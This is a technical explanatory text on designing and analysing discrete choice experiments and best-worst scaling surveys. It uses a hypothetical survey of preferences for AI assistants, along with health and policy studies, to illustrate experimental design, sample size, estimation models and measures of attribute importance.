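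A D-efficient design is chosen to estimate the coefficients as precisely as possible from a given number of tasks. In a logit with two options, a task is more informative when the options' levels differ widely and when the answer is hard to predict. Unpredictability is measured by P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a respondent chooses the first option. It equals 0.25 for an even split but only 0.07 when 92% of people would choose the same assistant. A computer calculates the variances and covariances that the estimated coefficients would have with one set of tasks and combines them into a single number, the D-error. It then replaces levels or whole tasks until the D-error stops falling.

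Since P depends on the coefficients, the researcher has to guess them before running the survey, using earlier studies, a pilot or judgement. These guesses are called priors. With priors of zero, every choice is treated as an even split, and only the differences in levels matter. Better priors let the computer avoid questions whose answers are nearly certain, but bad ones lead it to pick those questions. Suppose the researcher guesses that keeping conversations lowers utility by 0.40. An assistant that keeps them and costs $10 should then be as attractive as one that doesn't and costs $20. If the true loss is 3.00, about 93% of people will choose the assistant that doesn't keep conversations, and the researcher will learn little from the task.

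A Bayesian design uses a range of plausible values for each prior, which limits the effect of inaccurate priors. In *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Ride, Goranitis and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to state what kind of design they used and how they obtained it. One of their examples is a Bayesian design of 72 tasks in six blocks of 12. Three attributes were the same for both options in each task, which made the tasks easier and helped to avoid obvious answers.

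Even with good priors, the computer optimises the design for one particular formula for V, so if that formula has no interactions, the survey may be unable to detect them. Near-even choices are also the hardest to make, so respondents may answer them less consistently than the calculation assumes. D-efficient designs have nevertheless become the most common kind. Researchers used them in 13 of the 25 DCEs on medical AI for which Zhang and colleagues could identify the design. Loria-Rebolledo and colleagues report that most studies with such designs give no details of their priors, so readers can't check whether the priors were reasonable.

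### Balanced sets for best-worst scaling

The object case has no levels to combine, but the researcher still has to decide which items to show together. Respondents will choose an item as "most important" too often if it always appears beside unpopular ones. A balanced incomplete block design avoids this by showing each item, and each pair of items, equally often.

Showing every pair of 13 items together exactly once takes 13 tasks of four items. If the items are numbered from 1 to 13, the first task can contain items 1, 2, 4 and 10. Adding one to each number gives 2, 3, 5 and 11 for the second task, and so on, with 1 following 13. Each item appears in four tasks. Each task contains six pairs, so the 13 tasks contain 78, the number of pairs among 13 items.

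Such neat designs exist only for certain numbers of items. With 13 items, an item that appears in four tasks of four is shown with 4 × 3 = 12 others, so it can be paired once with each of the other 12 items. With 14 items, each item must appear a multiple of 13 times to be paired equally often with the other 13, and an even number of times to fill every task. Each item must therefore appear at least 26 times, which takes 91 tasks. Most researchers would rather drop an item or accept a nearly balanced design, and one survey about AI ethics principles had to do without a block design.

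Ride and colleagues used a block design to choose the items for their checklist. They showed 16 candidate items, six at a time, in 16 tasks, so each item appeared six times and each pair twice. To save effort, they split the tasks at random into two blocks of eight, and each expert answered one block. The full set of tasks is balanced, but the half that each expert saw may not be. This matters little for the group's average scores but more for comparing individual experts' scores.

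### How many people to ask

The most popular rule for the sample size of a DCE, from Johnson and Orme, is:

N = 500c / (ta)

Here c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t the number of tasks per person and a the number of options per task, not counting "neither". *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* applies the formula to a survey of women in India and Nigeria with up to three levels per attribute, ten tasks and two options per task, which gives 500 × 3 / (10 × 2) = 75. If 75 people each see 20 profiles, they see 1,500 altogether, so each level of a three-level attribute appears about 500 times.

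The result is a minimum, and Orme recommended at least doubling it. The formula does not account for how strongly people feel about an attribute, how much they differ, or how precise the answer has to be. The minimum also applies to each group the researcher wants to analyse separately. The researchers in the Indian contraceptive study planned for 125 women in each group and 500 in total. The rule gave 107 people for *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia*, but the researchers wanted at least 300, a common recommendation for drawing conclusions about a larger population.

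A calculation from expected coefficients addresses some of these gaps. The researcher takes the priors and the planned tasks, and works out the standard error (SE) that a coefficient would have if only one person answered. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient b at the usual 5% significance level, the required number is:

N = (2.8 × SE / b)²

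With the 18 orthogonal tasks described above, nine per person, and the invented coefficients, the SE for refusals is about 0.079. Detecting the coefficient of −0.05 would take about 20 people, compared with 84 under the rule of thumb. But detecting a coefficient of −0.01 would take nearly 500, and a researcher who stopped at 84 would probably conclude that refusals don't matter.

Detecting a coefficient is much easier than estimating it precisely. With 84 people, the 95% confidence interval for the refusals coefficient would run from about −0.033 to −0.067. Even if the researcher knew the errors coefficient exactly, one percentage point of errors could be equivalent to anything from three to six wrongful refusals. Halving the width of the interval would take about 336 people. These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone has the same coefficients and that nine answers from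 one person are as informative as one answer from each of nine people.

The weakness of this approach is that calculating the sample size requires coefficients that the researcher has to estimate from survey answers. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of Italian medical students' job choices, gives this as one reason for using the rule of thumb instead, and adds that there is no single accepted formula for models in which people's tastes differ. A researcher who needs such a model can simulate answers from invented respondents, estimate the model from those answers, and add respondents until the estimates are precise enough.

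### Piloting and reporting

A pilot can supply better priors and reveal unforeseen problems. It usually starts with a few people who think aloud as they answer, which shows whether they understand "wrongful refusals" as the researcher meant it. A larger trial then shows how long the survey takes and whether the coefficients have plausible signs. If nearly everyone in the trial picks the assistant that doesn't keep conversations, the researcher can widen the other levels before paying for the full sample. One study that Ride and colleagues cite used a pilot of 200 people per sample to update its priors. Many researchers skip this step, or at least don't mention it. Sabin and colleagues found pilots in 16 of 30 Iranian studies, and Merlo and colleagues found them in 25 of 34.

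*The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest view of current practice. It covers 1,279 health DCEs published from 2018 to 2023, about 213 a year, compared with 60 a year in Soekhai and colleagues' review of 2013 to 2017. Some of the increase comes from searching more databases. Most of the newer surveys were online, and many more came from Asia and Africa than before. Designs and statistical models had become more advanced, but researchers too often failed to describe their designs or tests of validity. The table shows the typical size of the surveys in two of the other reviews.

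| | Health DCEs, 2013–2017 (Soekhai and colleagues) | DCEs on AI in health care, 2021–2026 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | median 5, range 2 to 21 | most often 6, range 3 to 8 |
| Tasks per person | median 12, range 1 to 32 | range 5 to 30 |
| Respondents | median 401, range 35 to 30,600 | range 39 to over 2,000 |

Researchers running a DCE often turn for guidance to ISPOR, which published a ten-item checklist in 2011. According to *Exploring Community-Based Options for Reducing Youth Crime*, the checklist begins with the research question, the attributes and levels, and the construction of tasks. *Establishment of a value assessment framework for orphan drugs in China* also mentions ISPOR's more detailed guidance on experimental design and data analysis.

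DIRECT, a checklist by Ride and colleagues, lists 26 items that a paper should report so that readers can judge the study for themselves. A paper can report all of them and still describe a bad survey. Ride and colleagues chose the items with the help of 45 experts, all of whom rated reporting the final list of attributes and levels 6 or 7 out of 7 for importance. When Zhang and colleagues applied DIRECT to 27 papers on medical AI, the papers reported 84% of the items on average, but only ten stated which effects their design could estimate. Readers of the other 17 can't tell whether an interaction is missing because the researchers found none or because the choice tasks could not have revealed one.

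## Estimating the weights from the answers

A researcher can get a first set of results from an object-case survey by counting. Suppose privacy appears 300 times in a survey about AI assistants, and respondents pick it as most important 150 times and as least important 30 times. Its best-worst score is the difference divided by the number of showings:

(150 − 30) / 300 = 0.40

An item that people always call most important scores 1, and one that they always call least important scores −1.

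Some researchers use cruder counts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI*, scored advertising claims by how often people picked them as best, which ignores the "worst" answers. When they had a language model stand in for consumers, they divided the number of "best" answers by the number of "worst" answers, a ratio that is undefined for a claim never picked as worst.

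Counts are usually good enough when the design is balanced and the researcher only wants the average order of the items. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* supports this for the profile case. It reduced 1,760 answers from 55 patients to 20 totals by counting how often patients picked each of ten levels as best and as worst. The weights estimated from these totals had an almost perfectly linear relationship with those from a model of the individual answers (R² = 0.99).

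Counts from an unbalanced design can be far off because they don't account for the other items shown with each item, as a model can. Under the logit model, people would pick an item with a utility of 0 as best about 58% of the time if it appeared beside two items with utilities of −1, but only about 16% of the time beside two with utilities of 1.

### Modelling best and worst answers

Marketers use "MaxDiff" for the whole survey, but strictly speaking it is a model of how people answer. A respondent supposedly considers every possible pair of a best and a worst item and picks the pair that is furthest apart in utility, allowing for random error. If v is an item's utility, the probability of picking b as best and w as worst is:

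P(b best, w worst) = exp(v_b − v_w) / Σ exp(v_j − v_k)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. Suppose a question shows accuracy (v = 1), privacy (v = 0) and a low price (v = −1). The pair with accuracy as best and low price as worst contributes exp(2), or 7.39, and all six ordered pairs add up to 13.70, so the probability of this answer is about 0.54. The sum in Mühlbacher and colleagues' version of the formula also includes each item paired with itself, which no respondent can choose, and including those pairs would lower the probability to 0.44.

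In the sequential model, the respondent picks the best item first and then the worst of what remains. The probability that the respondent picks accuracy as best is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(−1)), or 0.67. For the choice of worst between privacy and price, the signs of the utilities flip, because a lower utility now makes an item more likely to be picked. The probability that the respondent picks price as worst is therefore exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 0.73. Multiplying the two gives 0.49, the probability of this pair of answers.

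| Best | Worst | MaxDiff model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Price | 54% | 49% |
| Accuracy | Privacy | 20% | 18% |
| Privacy | Price | 20% | 22% |
| Privacy | Accuracy | 3% | 3% |
| Price | Privacy | 3% | 7% |
| Price | Accuracy | 1% | 2% |

The sequential model sounds more like what people do, especially with five items, which form 20 ordered pairs. But the MaxDiff formula doesn't require anyone to compare all the pairs, because it also describes a person who picks a best and a worst item independently and starts again if they are the same. A good fit therefore doesn't show how people reached their answers. Both models also assume that "worst" answers mirror "best" answers, which the experiment by Huls and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

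Utilities such as 1, 0 and −1 are hard to read, so researchers often convert them to shares by dividing each item's exp(v) by the sum of exp(v) over all the items. Here the shares are about 67% for accuracy, 24% for privacy and 9% for price. These are the logit's predictions for how often people would pick each item if asked only for the best of the three.

The shares depend on the model as well as the answers. If people answered exactly as the MaxDiff model predicts, but a researcher fitted the sequential model, the estimated gaps between the items would be about a fifth wider and the shares would become 72%, 22% and 6%. The order of the items would stay the same, but anyone comparing shares from two surveys should check that both used the same model.

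### Maximum likelihood

In a DCE, counting how often people chose each level doesn't separate the attributes unless the design is balanced or random. Researchers normally estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients that would make the observed answers most probable. For any set of coefficients β, the logit gives a probability for the option that each person chose in each task. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole data set. The product is extremely small, so the computer adds up logarithms instead:

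LL(β) = Σ ln P(option that person n chose in task t)

The sum covers every person and every task. Suppose 71 of 100 people chose A in the earlier choice between assistants A and B. If A's lead in utility were 0, each answer would have a probability of 0.5 and the log-likelihood would be −69.3. With a lead of 2, the model predicts that 88% will choose A, and the 29 people who chose B lower the log-likelihood to −70.7. The log-likelihood is highest, at −60.2, when the lead is 0.90, which predicts the observed share of 71%.

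We can't tell from this one task how much of the 0.90 comes from errors, refusals or privacy. But the assistants differ in other ways in other tasks, and one set of coefficients has to account for all the answers together. The computer starts with a guess, often zero for every coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients until the log-likelihood stops rising.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the survey with new random samples from the same population. It is small when the log-likelihood drops steeply on either side of the best value. In the example it is 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 0.47 to 1.33. The standard error doesn't account for respondents who misread "wrongful refusals" or for a sample that doesn't resemble the population.

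The usual formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 100 answers came from ten people who each answered ten times and never changed their minds, there would be only ten independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.70. Real respondents fall somewhere between full independence and this perfect repetition. Researchers therefore use clustered standard errors, which allow answers from the same person to be related. Alternatively, they can repeatedly draw respondents at random from the sample, keeping each person's answers together, and see how much the estimates vary from draw to draw.

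### Coding the levels

The single coefficient of −0.20 per percentage point implies that the effect of errors is linear. To drop this assumption, the researcher estimates a separate coefficient for each level. With dummy coding, each coefficient measures a level's effect relative to a reference level. With effects coding, it measures the effect relative to the average of the attribute's levels, so the coefficients add up to zero.

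| Error rate | Dummy coding | Effects coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 (reference) | 0.80 |
| 6% | −0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.60 | −0.80 |

The gap between any two levels is the same in both columns, so the choice of coding doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change what each number means. Under effects coding, the 0 for a 6% error rate only means that 6% is as good as the average level. Respondents may still care a lot whether the rate is 6% or 2%.

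In the dermatology study, a thorough consultation had an effects-coded coefficient of 2.53 and a less thorough one −2.53. The value of thoroughness is the difference between them, about 5.07, so taking 2.53 as the value would understate it by half. Separate coefficients for the waiting times also showed that utility didn't rise evenly as the wait got shorter. Cutting the wait from three months to two added 0.54 to utility, while going from one month to an appointment the same week added 1.90.

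### What plain logit misses

The model so far assumes that everyone has the same coefficients. *Implementation preferences for the management of sexually transmitted infections*, a South African DCE, describes the results of such a model as those of the "average" individual, but the estimates can differ from the average of people's coefficients. Suppose half of the respondents don't mind if a provider keeps their conversations, and the other half lose 4 units of utility. In a choice between two assistants that differ only in this respect, 50% of the first half and 98% of the second would choose the private one, or 74% overall. From that 74%, a plain logit model would estimate a loss of 1.05, which matches nobody in the sample and is well below the average loss of 2.

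The predictions are also less accurate. Suppose the provider that keeps conversations cuts its price by $20, which is worth 0.80 units to everyone. Plain logit predicts that 44% will choose this assistant, even with the correct price coefficient. The true figure is 36%, because almost everyone in the second half still refuses it.

Plain logit also treats a person's repeated answers as unrelated, although someone who chose privacy in the first nine tasks will probably choose it in the tenth. Clustering the standard errors by person corrects them for this but doesn't change the coefficients or predictions. Three kinds of model let the coefficients differ between people.

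| Model | How coefficients can differ | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | Usually along a smooth curve whose shape the researcher chooses | The average and spread of each coefficient |
| Latent class | Between a few groups, with everyone in a group the same | The size and coefficients of each group, and each person's chance of belonging to it |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Along a smooth curve, usually a normal one | The average and spread, and estimated coefficients for each person |

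Zhang and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 DCEs on medical AI examined differences in preferences. Fifteen used mixed logit, ten used latent class models, and five used hierarchical Bayes; some used more than one.

### Mixed logit, latent classes and hierarchical Bayes

In a mixed logit, each person has their own coefficients, which stay the same from task to task. If the researcher knew them, the probability of all the person's answers would simply be the product of the logit probabilities. Since the coefficients are unknown, the computer draws many possible sets from a distribution, works out the product for each set and takes the average. In symbols, with L for a logit probability and g for the distribution:

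P(person's answers) = ∫ [L₁(β) × L₂(β) × … × L_T(β)] g(β) dβ

The computer then adjusts the average and spread of g until the whole sample's answers are as probable as possible. The spread shows whether an average near zero means that nobody cares or that people disagree. The model also avoids the unrealistic substitution between near-copies described earlier, because people who like one copy tend to like the other.

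The researcher has to choose the shape of the distribution. With a normal curve, an average privacy coefficient of −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, about 9% of people would appear to want the provider to keep their conversations. Some people may want this, but a normal curve would put a share of them above zero even if nobody did. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, compared four sets of distributions for American households' choices of electricity supplier. The averages were similar in all four, but the sets differed in the share of customers whose tastes were above or below a given level. A supplier looking for a small group of enthusiasts could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the distributions chosen.

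A latent class model replaces the curve with a set number of groups, say three, each with its own coefficients. It estimates the groups' sizes and coefficients together, and the researcher doesn't specify who belongs to which group. For the sample split over privacy, a two-class model could recover the two halves, whereas a normal curve would put many people around the average of 2, where there is nobody. But if tastes vary smoothly, the model will still divide people into classes, and those classes won't be real kinds of people.

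The researcher also has to decide how many classes to use. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, allowed up to ten and chose the number with the lowest score on an information criterion, which falls as the fit improves and rises as coefficients are added. The study also fitted a plain logit and a mixed logit to the same answers, which is sensible because a finding that appears under only one set of assumptions deserves less trust.

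Hierarchical Bayes has two levels. At the lower level, each person answers according to a logit with their own coefficients. At the upper level, everyone's coefficients come from a common distribution, which JMP's documentation page *Bayesian Parameter Estimates* specifies as multivariate normal. The computer proposes a small change to one person's coefficients and tends to keep it if the new values fit that person's answers and aren't too unusual for the group. After doing this for everyone, it updates the group's average and spread. It repeats this process thousands of times, discards the early rounds before the values settle, and averages each person's remaining values to get their estimate.

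Estimated coefficients include the scale parameter, so in both mixed logit and hierarchical Bayes, a respondent who answers more consistently can look like one who cares more about every attribute. The dermatology study warns that this can badly bias models with varying coefficients, and that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect preferences to cluster around a single peak. Researchers rarely check for differences in consistency. Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the 28 DCEs on medical AI did so.

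### How much of a person's estimate is their own?

With two assistants per task, a person's ten answers provide only ten yes-or-no facts, and the assistant survey needs seven coefficients if each level has its own. Fitting a separate logit for each respondent would often give absurd results, such as an infinite coefficient for someone who always chose the private assistant. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Lecture Notes 7*, recommend linking such estimates through a common distribution, as hierarchical Bayes does. Each person's estimates then draw on other respondents' answers where their own provide too little information.

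The individual estimate is approximately a weighted average of the estimate from the person's answers alone and the population average. The weight on the population average is the variance that remains after seeing the person's answers, divided by the variance of tastes in the population.

Revelt and Train measured this in a simulation, where they knew everyone's true coefficients. They simulated 300 customers choosing among three products with four features. Tastes for two of the features varied across customers, with a variance of 1. After ten choices, the variance for a customer was 0.33, so about a third of the estimate came from the population. With that weighting, if someone's own answers gave a privacy coefficient of −2.00 and the population average was −0.80, their estimate would be about −1.60.

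The next table gives the average error in the simulation for different numbers of choices. The last column is calculated from how widely the individual estimates varied.

| Choices per person | Average error in an individual's coefficient | Weight on the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.72 | about 84% |
| 10 | 0.45 | about 33% |
| 20 | 0.35 | about 23% |

Even after 50 choices, the average error was 0.25. These figures are also optimistic for a real survey, because Revelt and Train gave the computer the true population distribution and only two coefficients varied. With more coefficients and only two options per task, the population would supply much more than a third. This share also differs between attributes and is highest for those that a person's answers reveal least about.

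The estimates are still useful. Revelt and Train used each household's earlier choices of electricity supplier to predict its last choice, which was among four suppliers. The model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the household chose when it used only the population distribution, and 0.50 when it also used the household's earlier choices. The prediction improved for 260 of the 361 households and got worse for the rest.

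Individual estimates therefore work better for forecasting than for describing a particular person. They place unusual people too close to the average, so a table of them makes people look more alike than they are. The estimated spread of the population is a better measure of how much people disagree than the spread of the individual estimates.

### Estimating effects without a utility model

Political scientists often skip the utility model altogether. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that people choose a profile when one level of an attribute replaces another. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

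AMCE = E[Y(new level, rest) − Y(reference level, rest)]

Y is the chance that people choose a profile with the attributes in brackets, and E is an average over the profile's other attributes, the competing profiles and the respondents. To directly calculate the AMCE of a 10% error rate relative to 2%, researchers would show people an assistant with a 2% error rate against a rival, change the 2% to 10%, and record how much less often people chose it. They would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and every rival, and average the differences.

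Nobody can run that experiment, because the same person can't face the same task for the first time twice. Randomisation makes it unnecessary. If a computer assigns error rates at random, assistants with 2% errors and assistants with 10% errors will on average have the same refusals, privacy and prices, face the same rivals and be shown to the same kinds of people. Any difference in how often people choose them must come from the error rate or from chance. With the coefficients in the assistant example, people would choose about 656 of every 1,000 profiles with 2% errors and 343 of every 1,000 with 10%. The AMCE is the difference, −0.313.

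Researchers usually run an ordinary linear regression with one row per profile, in which the outcome is 1 if the respondent chose the profile and 0 if not. With dummy coding and independently randomised attributes, the coefficients estimate the average marginal component effects (AMCEs). The standard errors need clustering, partly because choosing one of two profiles always means rejecting the other.

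Estimating a weight for each attribute, rather than a rating for each profile, makes large surveys manageable. Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 Americans about imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes, which allowed 186,624 profiles. The respondents saw 3,466 of them, fewer than 2%. That is far too few to learn how people feel about each candidate, but every profile adds to the estimates for all eight attributes.

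Hainmueller and colleagues don't assume that people maximise utility or add up attributes, so the AMCE still describes the average effect if a respondent follows a rule of thumb or looks at a single feature. They do assume that earlier tasks don't influence later answers and that the order of the profiles on the screen doesn't matter. Researchers can test both assumptions, for example by comparing answers to the first task with the rest. Every combination of interest must also have some chance of appearing. In a survey about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues used profiles of doctors and research scientists only with at least two years of college. A simple comparison of occupations would then pick up some of the effect of education, so the researcher has to compare immigrants with the same education and average the differences.

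An AMCE measures a change in probability, while a logit coefficient measures a change in utility. In the assistant example, going from 2% errors to 10% lowers utility by 1.60 in every task. This cuts the chance of choosing the assistant from 50% to 17% in an evenly matched task, but perhaps only from 95% to 80% if the assistant was far ahead. The AMCE averages such drops over the profiles in the survey, so it can change when the other attributes' levels do, even if tastes stay the same. It can also be zero when effects on different people cancel out, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns.

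The two approaches can be combined. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) fits a logit with separate coefficients for different groups of respondents and averages its predicted probabilities to get an AMCE for each group. An AMCE alone is enough to show whether a lower error rate makes people more likely to choose an assistant, but predicting the choice between two particular assistants requires a model of how the attributes combine.

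## Turning estimates into statements of relative importance

In the assistant survey, the coefficient for keeping conversations is −0.80 and the coefficient for errors is −0.20. The first is the effect of going from "not kept" to "kept", and the second is the effect of a one-percentage-point increase in the error rate, so their ratio doesn't show that privacy matters four times as much as accuracy. If the researcher had counted errors per 1,000 answers instead of per 100, the error coefficient would be −0.02 and every prediction would stay the same.

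Lancsar, Louviere and Flynn (2007), in *Several methods to investigate relative attribute impact in stated preference experiments*, faced the same problem when they asked 64 people in Calgary how bystanders should treat cardiac arrests in public places. Respondents could wait for an ambulance or choose one of three schemes that put defibrillators on site. In the simplest model, the price coefficient was only −0.0037 per dollar, while a trained helper added 0.18 to utility and an untrained one subtracted 0.18. But prices ranged from $170 to $380, and over that range price changed utility by 0.78, about twice the 0.36 difference between the two kinds of helper. Statistical significance is no better a guide to importance, because it only shows whether the sample was large enough to distinguish an effect from zero.

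Lancsar and colleagues describe five ways to put attributes on a common scale: exchange rates, money values, changes in choice probability, contribution to model fit, and the profile case of best-worst scaling. Market researchers often report a sixth, the importance share.

### Importance shares

An attribute's importance share is its utility range, from its best level to its worst, divided by the sum of the ranges of all the attributes. The table shows the shares for the assistant survey with error rates from 2% to 10% and then from 2% to 4%, using the same coefficients for both.

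| Attribute | Range (errors 2–10%) | Share | Range (errors 2–4%) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.60 | 41% | 0.40 | 15% |
| Refusals | 0.70 | 18% | 0.70 | 26% |
| Conversations | 0.80 | 21% | 0.80 | 30% |
| Price | 0.80 | 21% | 0.80 | 30% |

Errors go from having the largest share to the smallest, although nobody's preferences have changed. The second set of shares would help a company choose among models that all make errors in 2% to 4% of their answers, but it wouldn't show that users care least about accuracy.

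The shares also depend on which attributes are in the survey, because they have to add up to 100%. Leaving out price would raise the first share for errors from 41% to 52%. An attribute that nobody cares about still gets a share, since the estimates for its levels will differ a little by chance.

*Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* shows how easily the range of levels can distort comparisons of importance. The risk of nausea had the highest coefficient, at 2.45 for no risk, compared with 1.48 for no risk of nerve damage. But the nausea levels went up to 50% and the nerve damage levels only to 15%. If both effects were linear, a percentage point of nerve damage risk would matter about twice as much to patients as a percentage point of nausea risk.

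Lancsar and colleagues go further and call direct comparisons of utility ranges meaningless, because a range mixes the weight of an attribute with the distance between its levels. In their invented example of a doctor's appointment, length has a weight of 0.2 and levels 0.7 apart, while location has a weight of 0.5 and levels 0.3 apart. A DCE reveals only the products, 0.14 and 0.15, which are almost the same. This is a good reason not to read a range as a pure weight, but "meaningless" seems too strong. Only the products affect what people choose, so a share does describe how much each attribute can matter within the stated levels. Researchers should therefore print the levels next to the shares.

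### Exchange rates and money values

An exchange rate is the ratio of two coefficients, so it doesn't depend on the range. One percentage point of errors is worth four wrongful refusals per 100 (0.20 / 0.05), whether the survey's error rates stop at 4% or at 10%. The scale parameter multiplies both coefficients, so it cancels out.

The rate is constant only if both effects are linear. Suppose that raising errors from 2% to 6% lowers utility by 0.40, and raising them from 6% to 10% lowers it by another 1.20. The range is still 1.60 and the importance share still 41%, but a percentage point is worth two refusals at the low end and six at the high end. In the Calgary study, the chance of survival had a nonlinear effect and interacted with other attributes, so Lancsar and colleagues had to choose a level of survival before calculating its dollar value.

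If the second attribute is price, the exchange rate is a willingness to pay, such as the $5 a month for each percentage point off the error rate. These amounts are easy to compare with costs, but they all depend on the price coefficient, so a bias in it distorts them all. They also depend on what people can afford, which matters when a researcher combines the answers of rich and poor respondents.

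Willingness to pay describes someone who is certain to use the product. To value an improvement for everyone, the researcher has to allow for people who use something else. Suppose assistant B cuts its error rate from 6% to 2%. A committed user of B gains 4 × $5 = $20 a month, but only 29% of people choose B over A before the change, and 48% after it. Economists handle this with the compensating variation, which in this case is:

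(1 / 0.04) × [ln Σ exp(V after) − ln Σ exp(V before)]

Each sum includes every assistant on offer. A's utility stays at −1.55 and B's rises from −2.45 to −1.65, so the improvement is worth about $7.58 per person per month. The improvement would be worth nothing if nobody chose B either before or after the change.

### Choice probabilities and market simulators

A company usually wants to know how a change would affect its sales. Market researchers estimate this directly with simulators that calculate predicted shares. The user enters the features of every product on the market, changes one of them and sees how the shares change. The next table shows the results of such changes for assistants A, B and C. Assistant C is free, makes errors in 10% of its answers, wrongly refuses 5 requests in 100 and keeps no conversations.

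| | A | B | C | B's monthly revenue per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current features | 53% | 21% | 26% | $214 |
| B stops keeping conversations | 42% | 38% | 21% | $377 |
| B also doubles its price to $20 | 48% | 29% | 24% | $577 |

If B doubled its price, it would lose customers but earn more from those who stayed. Simulators often do this calculation for each respondent, using that respondent's coefficients, and then average the results.

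The simulated shares describe people who see all three assistants side by side with their features spelled out, but real customers may never have heard of B. Lancsar and colleagues therefore warn that predictions beyond the sample need recalibrating with market data. One method is to add a constant to each product's utility so that the simulated shares match the real ones. If A and B each had 40% of the market and C had 20%, B's utility would rise by 0.63 and A's and C's would each fall by 0.27. The simulator would then predict that private conversations raise B's share from 40% to 60%, instead of from 21% to 38%. The constants correct only the starting shares, so if customers give less attention to features than survey respondents do, the real increase will be smaller than predicted.

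### Contribution to model fit

Another approach is to re-estimate the model without one attribute and see how far the log-likelihood falls. In the Calgary study, removing survival lowered it by 127, compared with 8.3 for price, 7.7 for the type of helper and 7.5 for the form of payment. Lancsar and colleagues added up the falls for all the attributes and interactions, and survival accounted for 78% of the total.

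This measure exaggerates the lead of the strongest attribute and is even more sensitive to the range of levels than importance shares are, because the falls grow roughly with the square of the differences in utility. In the assistant survey with randomly drawn levels, errors would account for about 54% of the total, compared with an importance share of 41%, and refusals for about 11%, compared with 18%. The attributes must also vary independently, because otherwise a correlated attribute could make up for the missing one. The measure's advantage is that it works even when no attribute is numeric.

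Survival ranked first and location last under all four methods that Lancsar and colleagues applied to these data. The type of helper and the form of payment changed order between methods, but their money values were $44 and $43, so their order means little.

### Average utilities in the profile case

In the profile case, people compare levels of different attributes directly, so the researcher can calculate the average utility of each attribute's levels, which Lancsar and colleagues call the attribute's impact. In the dermatology survey described earlier, these averages are quite different from the gaps between levels.

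| Attribute | Average utility, relative to waiting time | Gap between best and worst levels |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's expertise | 1.37 | 2.73 |
| Convenience | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| Thoroughness | 0.37 | 5.07 |
| Waiting time | 0 | 3.51 |

Expertise has the highest average, but thoroughness makes the most difference. Lancsar and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated surveys and found that it usually put the averages in the right order. However, they generated the answers from the same model they then estimated, so the test shows that the calculation works, but not whether people answer as the model assumes.

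The averages also depend on which levels the survey includes. If the survey had left out the three-month wait, the average for waiting time would have been 0.47 higher, and waiting time would have moved from last place to above thoroughness. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* concedes that the average is of little use for an attribute with only two extreme levels. It also distinguishes impact from importance, a broader concept that psychologists had spent 40 years investigating, largely without success.

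### What "importance" can mean

| Question | Measure | Does it depend on the survey's levels? |
|---|---|---|
| How much can each attribute matter among the options on offer? | Importance share | Yes |
| How much of one thing would people give up for another? | Exchange rate | Only if the effects are curved |
| What is an improvement worth in money? | Willingness to pay, or compensating variation if people can switch products | Only if the effects are curved |
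| How many people would choose differently? | Change in choice probability | No, but it depends on the starting point and the competitors |
| Which attributes best explain the answers to this survey? | Contribution to model fit | Yes, strongly |
| Which attributes have the most attractive levels on average? | Average utility in the profile case | Yes |

Whether accuracy is more important than privacy depends on which changes in each are being compared. To the people in the example, reducing errors from 10% to 2% matters twice as much as keeping their conversations private, but reducing them from 4% to 2% matters half as much as privacy. For most purposes, the exchange rate is the best number to report because readers can apply it to whatever changes interest them.

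### Acceptable risk and weight-loss devices

Medical regulators use exchange rates to ask how much risk patients would accept for a benefit. The maximum acceptable risk is the added risk that exactly cancels the benefit. In the assistant example, private conversations add 0.80 to utility, so people would accept an error rate up to four percentage points higher, or up to 16 more refusals per 100. They would not accept both, because the two together would lower utility by 1.60. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* covers treatments that carry several risks at once.

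The best-known application comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) ran a DCE about weight-loss devices with 540 American adults whose body mass index was 30 or more. They used the results to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss patients would accept for a given risk, and the largest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death only if they lost at least about 10% of their body weight and kept it off for five years.

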